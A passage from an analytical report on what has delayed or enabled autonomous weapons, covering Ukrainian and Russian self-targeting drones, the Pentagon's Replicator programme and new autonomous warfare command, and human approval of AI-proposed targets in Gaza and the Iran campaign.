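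Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, was much keener on autonomy. He compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons and argued that countries that have them will be protected. Several generals thought his plans for robotic warfare were naive, and President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in the summer after a power struggle. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that the dispute was also about infantry tactics, defence contracts and politics. The generals doubted that machines could replace soldiers in the trenches. That is a doubt about technology and tactics, so it is weak evidence that they insisted on human approval of each attack.

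The policy also allows automatic defence. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor drone to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The same reasoning applies to the Phalanx guns on ships.

### Fibre-optic drones and other ways to keep the pilot

Besides autonomy, another way to counter jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. A thin glass fibre unwinds from a spool as the drone flies and carries the pilot's commands and the video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Hills and buildings do not interrupt the video either, and the pilot can watch the target until impact. Fibre-optic drones give a person more control than terminal guidance does, because the pilot can still turn the drone away in the last seconds.

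A fibre-optic drone has to carry its spool, cannot fly farther than the fibre reaches and loses its link if the fibre breaks. It also needs a pilot for the whole flight, which is a serious drawback in this war. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, partly because of attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Ukrainian front-line units had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

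| Problem | Fibre-optic control | Terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the target | Solves it | Solves it if the pilot locks on in time | Solves it |
| Jamming along the whole route | Solves it within the fibre's range | Does not solve it | Solves it if the drone can navigate alone |
| Unskilled pilots | Does not solve it | Helps greatly | Removes the need for a pilot |
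| Danger to pilots | Does not solve it | Does not solve it | Helps, though people still launch the drone |
| Telling friend from foe | The pilot does this | The pilot does this | The software must do this |

Ukraine is looking for other ways to protect pilots. For now it wants them to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, though it still aims for full autonomy in the long term. Some drones switch radio frequencies when the enemy jams the one they are using. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled the machines remotely.

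Even some drones that fly deep into Russia have still needed a pilot. The Ukrainian Lyutyi, which was reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route autonomously in 2025. Its final approach was still mainly manual, even though targets could be more than 1,250 kilometres away.

### Ukrainian tests without a pilot

In June 2026 Kokhanovskyi disclosed that about two years earlier Ukraine had tested drones that operated with no human involvement after launch. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They travelled 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had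 no video feed or other contact with the drones.

People then sent piloted drones to inspect the area. They found a truck and a few dead soldiers, two according to Small Wars Journal, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. Nobody had recorded the attacks. Kokhanovskyi had not taken part in the test. Lrytas reports that he supplied the technology, while *Potrjeno* reports that the drones were not from his company. The test probably took place much as he described it, but the claim that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is an inference from the later inspection.

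Kokhanovskyi said Ukraine had never put the system into wider use. Drones instructed to destroy everything in an area need very little ability to distinguish targets, so a successful test did not show that they were ready for places with friendly troops or civilians. If the ban was already in force then, it could also have stopped the project.

Fedorov told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a newer drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that it selects its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. These tests are hard to reconcile with an absolute ban, so either the ban allows experiments or the government applies it less strictly than the companies suggested.

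### The strike of 6 July 2026

Russia had also used drones with some ability to choose targets. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian military intelligence said that one model, the V2U, navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain and selects targets with the help of a Jetson Orin computer. Ukrainian officials say that Russia began testing autonomous drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia in May 2026.

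On 6 July one of these drones, a small Molniya that resembles a model aeroplane, attacked a petrol station there. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructs the attack from the findings of drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once near it, the drone selected its own target, probably the propane tanks, but hit a wall on the way and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the men as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

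The investigators had several kinds of evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists point by point. They do not all support the same conclusion.

| Evidence | What it supports | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals | No pilot was steering them by radio | A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, and nor does one on an optical fibre |
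| The onboard computer contained unencrypted pictures of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks along its route | Navigation is not target selection |
| The code showed which types of object the drone could recognise and attack | The drone could select its final target | The code is known only from Ukrainian officials' descriptions |
| Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed they were Jetson Orins | Russia was putting capable computers into drones of this kind | The photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people |

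This is good evidence that the drone chose its final target by itself. The code is the most important evidence, because the terrain pictures and missing antennas would also fit a drone that only navigates to a point. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but Nvidia's confirmation supports Ukraine's account of the hardware.

Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians. Her statement does not cover soldiers, such as those who reportedly died in the Ukrainian test. War on the Rocks describes the weapon as having "no human involvement", but in the reconstruction, people chose the city, the date and the petrol station. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon could be semi-autonomous if the station counts as the target, because the software then chose only the point of impact, but it was autonomous if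 the target was the propane tanks, which the drone selected.

The operators had sent the drone to a petrol station, and local air defence officials say that Russia's tests deliberately targeted civilian objects such as pumps and tanks, as well as military recruitment centres, so the deaths also do not show that the software confused civilians with soldiers. Requiring a Russian operator to approve the final target would not necessarily have protected anyone at the station, because a pilot might have steered around the wall and hit the propane.

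### How many autonomous drones are in use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. No later count appears to be public. The figure is also a poor measure of autonomous weapons, because these drones used AI for functions such as recognising targets and steering towards them.

Use has grown since then. By January 2026 both armies were using drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Ukraine wants to put machine vision and AI on "100%" of its front-line drones, Fedorov told Resilience Media. At $50 to $100 per module, equipping two million drones would cost $100 million to $200 million, or 4 to 7 per cent of the $2.8 billion that Ukraine allocated to attack drones in 2025. Price alone should not prevent the plan,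 but many drones would also need digital cameras, and fitting ZIR System's kit to a new model could take several weeks to a month.

No reliable count exists of drones that select their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine could increasingly do so when jamming prevented direct control. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is rare and that most systems still have an operator in or on the loop. Both accounts can be right, since a drone may have the ability without its unit using it. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small groups of Ukrainian drones also determine among themselves which will attack first and when, but that is different from selecting the target.

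Autonomous targeting may spread next to longer-range weapons. A study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) describes Russian work on jet-powered drones and cruise missiles that would find and strike targets without human involvement. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Such computers can also be used for navigation, so this does not prove that the missile selects targets.

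### What set the date

Comparing Ukraine with Russia can separate the effect of rules from the effect of technology, because Russia has no known human-control requirement. Russia had the same need as Ukraine, similar drones and access to the same Nvidia computers through resellers. Yet its known use of drones that select their own targets still looked experimental in the summer of 2026. Some failed to detonate, and the one at the petrol station flew into a wall. This suggests that abolishing Ukraine's rule in 2024 or 2025 would not have put large numbers of reliable autonomous drones into service.

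The comparison is imperfect because the two countries need different levels of reliability. Russia has been testing its drones over a Ukrainian city, where a mistake kills Ukrainians. Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory, near its own soldiers and civilians, so it has more reason to wait for better software. T_technology can therefore be later for Ukraine than for Russia even if their engineers are equally good.

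| Weapon | Position in 2026 | Likely binding constraint | Would dropping human-control demands have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance | Both sides use many | Production and fitting, after the software became good enough | No, since a person already selects the target |
| Ukrainian interceptors such as Octopus | Designed to work without approval of each interception | Not a human-control rule | No |
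| Russian drones that select their own targets | Combat tests, with civilian deaths | Probably technology | No such demand is known |
| Ukrainian drones that select their own targets | Tests in Crimea, no mass production | Technology in 2025; technology or the ban in 2026 | Probably not in 2025, possibly in 2026 |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Companies are seeking looser rules, which they would have little reason to do if they expected to have nothing to sell for years, so the ban may have begun to delay some Ukrainian weapons by 2026. The weapons most likely to be affected are those meant for areas without civilians or Ukrainian troops, where failing to tell targets from other people matters less. But Ukraine's stated reason for the ban is the risk of hitting the wrong people, and the authorities are discussing changes because the software is improving. As long as they keep to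 that reasoning, better target recognition will also lead them to permit these drones sooner.

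## Replicator and the Pentagon's drive for mass autonomous systems

Ukraine's use of cheap drones in very large numbers prompted the Pentagon to start its own programme, the Replicator Initiative, for a possible war with China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it on 28 August 2023. *DOD's Replicator Program*, Greenwalt's (2023) testimony to Congress, quotes her promise to "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Attritable systems are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

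The reasoning was partly about cost. To use invented figures, an enemy that fires a $1 million missile at a $100,000 drone spends ten times what the drone cost. Large numbers of drones would also spread out American combat power, so that an enemy could not cripple it by sinking a few expensive ships.

Hicks used "autonomous" for much more than weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that she also meant sensor pods, supply-carrying ground vehicles and communications satellites. Officials have confirmed that the systems include the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and three other drones, the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. The Pentagon reportedly also chose an underwater vehicle, the Dive-LD, and it hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and command. In September 2024 it added a second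 phase for defences against small drones.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands promised

Officials long said that the programme was on schedule. In December 2024 Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, said the programme was "in good shape" to provide thousands of systems by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft.

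By the deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of Replicator drones. T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase until the summer of 2025, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), which quotes him, attributes a similar figure to several current and former officials. The Congressional Research Service relies on only one former official for it. The Washington Times (2025) notes that the exact number is secret, so nobody outside the government can check it.

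Allen did not consider this a failure. He said the programme was on track to meet its goal when he left, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025). Whether it succeeded depends largely on whether one counts drones that units have received or drones that the Pentagon has ordered. Hicks promised to field them, so the programme missed its target, though the contracts suggest that it would reach the target late. Supporters also told The Washington Times that the larger aim was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology.

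### Reported causes of the shortfall

The Wall Street Journal published a detailed explanation on 26 September 2025. According to DroneXL (2025), the newspaper found that several of the chosen drones had repeatedly failed in tests. Asia Times mentions unreliable hardware, slow or costly production, and software that could not coordinate drones from different manufacturers. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* adds that the armed forces struggled to work out how to use some of the systems. All three summarise the same newspaper report, so their agreement does not make it more reliable. A Defense One (2026) commentary gives nearly the same causes and may draw on the same report.

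| Possible cause | What the accounts report | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable or unfinished systems | Drones failed in tests, and some were incomplete or existed only as concepts | T_technology |
| Coordination software | The Pentagon had no software that could command large, mixed groups of drones | T_technology |
| Production | Manufacturers were too slow and too expensive, with thousands of drones still on order at the deadline | T_money and production |
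| Money | About $1 billion over two years, from separate requests | T_money and production |
| Purchasing rules | Normal procedures were too slow for a two-year deadline | T_money and production |
| Uncertainty about use | The forces struggled to work out how to use some drones | T_organisation |
| Human-control policy | None of these accounts mentions it | T_rules |

The binding-constraint test gives a date for one weapon, but Replicator promised a total number across many different systems, so the constraint can differ from one drone to the next. For the thousands on contract in mid-2025, the constraint was apparently production, since the Pentagon had already chosen and ordered them. A factory that makes 100 drones a month, for example, needs 20 months to make 2,000, so it can meet a 24-month deadline only if it gets the contract within four months of the announcement. Drones still in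 development could not have arrived on time at any rate of production.

The funding mattered mainly because of its timing. The Congressional Research Service lists a request to move $300 million from other programmes in fiscal 2023, $200 million that Congress provided for 2024, and a request for $500 million for 2025. The $1 billion total would buy 5,000 systems at an average of $200,000 each, or 2,000 at $500,000, but some of it had to pay for software. A larger budget could have bought more drones, but it would have sped up delivery of those already on order only if manufacturers had used it to expand their factories.

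Greenwalt warned in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules. Hicks agreed. *Move Fast and Scale*, her history of the programme with Sherman for Harvard's Belfer Center, says that planning a budget and getting the money normally takes two years, as long as the whole programme was supposed to last. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, a stopgap law largely freezes spending at its previous level, and by their count the Pentagon had spent nearly five years since 2011 under such laws. Hicks started the programme and Sherman wrote her speeches, so both have an interest in its reputation. But Greenwalt, who had no part in it, had made a similar diagnosis before anyone knew the result.

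### Where a human-control rule could have mattered

The Congressional Research Service mentions Directive 3000.09 only as one of the standards against which Congress might check the programme, and does not suggest that the directive slowed anything. One reason may be the choice of systems. The Ghost-X and the Dive-LD are mainly for reconnaissance and survey work, and the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. The Altius can attack, but Anduril leaves the decision to attack to an operator.

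The directive may still have influenced which systems the Pentagon picked. Officials with two years to deliver had good reason to avoid any weapon that required two rounds of high-level approval. If they passed over a promising autonomous munition for that reason, the directive delayed that munition, even though it delayed none of the systems they chose. No account describes such a case, and the programme's secrecy makes one hard to find. In November 2023, an Associated Press report carried by Newsday expected Replicator to speed up decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. According to a longer copy of the report on the blog Mesazona (2023), it was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, and a spokeswoman would not say.

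A requirement for human approval could also limit how many drones a force can use at once. With one pilot per drone, 3,000 drones need 3,000 pilots. Software that lets one person command 20 drones would reduce that to 150. But if each approval takes 10 seconds, approving 20 attacks would take that person more than three minutes. This problem arises only once the coordination software works, and the Pentagon did not yet have working software in 2025.

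### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon responded to the shortfall mostly by reorganising. In 2025 it moved the whole programme from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, as it confirmed to The Washington Times in November. According to Defense One, the group's budget was unprecedented in size.

In mid-2026 Hegseth put that group, the Defense Innovation Unit and the task force for counter-drone defences under a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary of defence and oversees development, purchasing, delivery and maintenance across the department. On 30 September he announced that a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command would follow. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new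 four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He had also blamed procedure in July 2025, accusing the previous administration of having "deployed red tape" while rivals built millions of cheap drones a year, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*.

Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. They are to try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers, engineers and companies develop weapons together, and commanders near the front have more say over spending. In an open letter of 19 October, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that they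 did not say when this operational testing would begin. The approach could catch drones that are marketed as finished but are not, which was one of Replicator's problems. It could still miss rare targeting errors, because those may not show up in a competition.

Vincent reports that West and Strasiser set out the timetable in a memorandum of 30 November. They planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and to have a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that if Congress did not pass legislation, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers.

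Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon needs from Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent writes that it requires a law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm a four-star commander and that special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Senate committee's draft defence bill, which would also write rules on human judgment into law, includes a similar body called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The House had no matching provision. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the bill's support for the command as tenuous.

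The Senate draft would give the command its own budget line and career fields, and the authority to run operational tests. That authority could shorten the wait for testing, but the organisation responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service would then help judge whether they are good enough.

### The barriers that Hegseth listed

Hegseth's 28 September memorandum on counter-drone weapons is more specific about procedure than his speeches. It mainly concerns defences for military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites within the United States. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes most of its measures, and ExecutiveGov reported the 10-day limit on legal reviews.

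| Barrier | Purpose of the approval | What Hegseth ordered | Human-control requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approval | To check that a system is secure enough to connect to military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months for tested systems | No |
| Radio spectrum | To stop radars, jammers and data links from interfering with other users | A review within 30 days of how to speed up approval | No |
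| Safety review | To find hazards to troops and bystanders | A shared store of technical data and hazard assessments | Not as such |
| Legal review | To check that a weapon and its use are lawful | A decision within 10 days of receiving the necessary information | Not as such, though lawyers may consider the human role |

Only the legal review resembles a human-control requirement. Lawyers who assess a counter-drone gun may ask who decides to fire it, and some may insist on an operator. But Hegseth gave them a deadline and did not tell them to change their standard. A safety review could also lead to a demand for a manual off switch, but that gives people less control than approving every shot.

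Hegseth also wrote that defence against drones would "not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions" and told officials to treat delay as an operational risk. His silence about human approval is therefore more informative than a cautious official's would be.

The memorandum is weaker evidence about other weapons. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised base defences from the senior review, so the review would not have delayed the weapons Hegseth was writing about, even if it was delaying attack drones elsewhere. Jamming a drone over an American city also raises problems with civilian radio and air traffic that a loitering munition over an enemy's coast does not. The memorandum shows that ordinary permissions can take months, but not how long approvals for autonomous attack take.

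### GAO's study of ten AI projects

Like formal approvals, the Pentagon's broader guidelines for what it calls responsible AI could also slow deployment. The guidelines began with ethical principles in 2020, which a 2021 memorandum turned into six tenets covering matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the department follows the guidelines.

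GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* give the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
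|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six said their teams had identified some, four said they had not |
| Project requirements | Four said these did not match the responsible-AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine had established them in their guidance or begun to |

The answers need careful interpretation, because a team that has identified risks may only have looked harder than one that has not. The two accounts also differ on the requirements. KJZZ, which carries a National Public Radio report, writes that they were not "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that none of them matched. Some projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautioned against generalising from ten cases. The department had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher.

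The four projects had continued even though their requirements did not match the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told National Public Radio that the tenets were in a memorandum and did not have the force of a department instruction. They were apparently too weak to delay a project that did not follow them.

GAO was more worried that too little oversight would slow adoption. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. A council meant to resolve common problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during those months. According to ExecutiveGov's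 *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO warned that these gaps in staffing and coordination could slow the delivery of AI. This is plausible, because commanders are more likely to use a system whose limits they understand, and teams without expert advice may repeat each other's mistakes. But GAO did not identify a project that arrived late for this reason.

The tenets affect how well a person can judge an attack, though they do not require a person to approve one. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that appropriate human judgment depends on testing, training and a solid understanding of the conditions in which a system works. An operator who doesn't know that a drone confuses tractors with tanks in fog cannot correct for it. In that sense, the vacant posts are a problem for human control as well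 as for speed.

Hegseth, by contrast, said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being restructured.

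### Money, organisation and the adoption of drones

Years before he worked on Directive 3000.09, Horowitz proposed a general explanation of why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others do not. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes what other forces need in order to copy an innovation once someone has demonstrated it.

Armed forces need money to adopt an innovation, and how much depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian uses already fund the technology's development. They also need the capacity to reorganise themselves, which Horowitz calls organisational capital. A force has more of it if it spends freely on experiments, defines its main task broadly, and is too young to have accumulated many groups that can block change. These two needs lead to four predictions.

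| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Many forces adopt it quickly | Flexible forces adopt it, including poor ones, and rigid ones fall behind |
| High cost | Rich states adopt it | Few forces manage it |

Aircraft carriers, one of the cases in the book, require a great deal of both money and organizational change, and few navies have mastered them. Small drones are cheap and rely heavily on civilian technology, but they require new units, new training and new ways of fighting. Under the theory, flexible forces should therefore adopt them first, and a rich but rigid force should lag.

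Replicator fits that prediction. Its $1 billion over two years is less than 0.1 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the president requested for defence in fiscal 2027, so the United States could afford far more. Ukraine, a much poorer country, was building far more drones at the time. Hicks and Sherman also describe a long history of resistance to drones. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, had trouble persuading the Air Force that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in its future. The Navy turned a planned carrier drone for surveillance and strike into a tanker. Two analysts blamed a bureaucracy protecting the status quo, though Hicks and Sherman accept that the tanker may have been the wiser choice.

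The comparison with Ukraine makes the theory look stronger than it is, however. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and its cheapest attack drones had to fly only a few kilometres. American drones for the Pacific need much greater range and must withstand harsh weather at sea, which makes them harder to build and more expensive. The United States has also moved quickly under wartime pressure. After Gates pushed for mine-resistant vehicles, it sent tens of thousands of them to Iraq and Afghanistan. That programme had an almost unlimited budget and used proven technology.

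The theory also explains little about drones that fail their tests, because it assumes that the innovation already works. Organisation may still have been part of the cause, if the armed forces' earlier reluctance to buy cheap drones held back production. According to Hicks and Sherman, the American industry for such drones had not matured by 2023, and a Chinese company, DJI, dominated the civilian market. If the armed forces had bought cheap drones in quantity ten years earlier, manufacturers might have had better products and larger factories by 2023. But DJI also owed its lead to state support and civilian customers, so it is uncertain how much difference earlier military orders would have made.

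Adoption-capacity theory does not treat human-control rules as a separate factor, but they can affect adoption through the organisation, as when officers mistakenly believe that policy prohibits autonomous weapons. A new purchasing process will not correct that belief, but Project Agincourt could if training for the new career fields covers the policy properly. The Army's guidance of 1 October, summarised in National Law Review, calls for autonomous combat vehicles and weapons for long-range fire by fiscal 2028, so Army planners will soon have to find out what Directive 3000.09 permits.

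## Human approval under time pressure

A requirement for human approval need not delay a weapon's delivery, but it could still slow the fighting, depending on how long somebody spends reviewing each target before an attack. Armed forces now have software that proposes targets much faster than people used to find them. People still decide what to attack, so these decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but they show how people handle a long queue of targets awaiting approval. The best-known examples come from Israel's war in Gaza and the American air campaign against Iran.

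### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One unnamed source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

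The Guardian reported that the army had used the database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or about a day for 20 officers working ten hours each. At ten minutes per name, the same officers would need about a month. The army may not have approved an attack on everyone on the list, but the example shows how much time a very short review can save.

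Ynetnews reports that sources also said the army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would not catch any of the men listed by mistake.

At least one senior officer saw human approval as an obstacle before the war. AllSides' *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces a passage from the +972 article that discusses a 2021 book, which +972 attributed to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding to approve them.

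The Israeli military (IDF) rejected these claims in a response to the Guardian. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each one. But *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

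The IDF's statement and the unnamed sources' accounts could both be accurate, because the statement sets out the rules and the sources describe what officers did. An officer under pressure may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. The statement gives no figure for how long reviews took.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. On that account, the most important human decision was a general one about how certain the army had to be. This could still count as human control, but people who hear that a human approved a strike usually imagine a judgment about that particular strike.

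### Maven and the air campaign against Iran

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The main contractor is Palantir, an American data company. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Its image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select that target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. The software also includes a language model, reportedly Anthropic's Claude, which helps rank targets.

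Most of the time saved is in preparing the decision. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

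| Period | Targets | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes |
| Pace after three weeks | 300–500 a day | 2.9–4.8 minutes |

According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. If so, keeping a human in the loop did not prevent a very fast campaign.

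### What 86 seconds per target means

The 86-second interval comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 targets. A single officer approving every target in turn, day and night, could have spent at most 86 seconds on each. Each extra officer working in parallel adds another 86 seconds per target, so ten officers could have spent more than 14 minutes on each.

The 86 seconds is only an average. If one officer approved 900 well-known military bases in 20 seconds each, more than 11 minutes would remain for each of the other 100 targets. The reviews also did not have to happen on the day of the attack, because planners were choosing targets before the war began. Several people normally examine a target before a strike, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

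Neither the pace of the strikes nor Cooper's assurance can therefore establish whether people reviewed targets carefully before approving them. Records of how long each person spent on each target would be better evidence, but none appear to be public. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

By the same arithmetic, careful review need not slow a planned campaign much, but it would require more trained reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of work, which can be done in a day if seven officers are on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that means 21 people. A force that has replaced a staff of 2,000 with a team of 20 could add these reviewers and still have a far smaller staff than before.

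### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to more than 170.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) found that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

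The account of what went wrong comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that the military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack then left less time to finalise targets. Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours.

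The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials quoted by Military Times also blamed people rather than AI, citing old data entered by people. None of these accounts establishes that AI independently chose the school.

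Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed about 167 hours. It is uncertain whether the team would have spotted the school.

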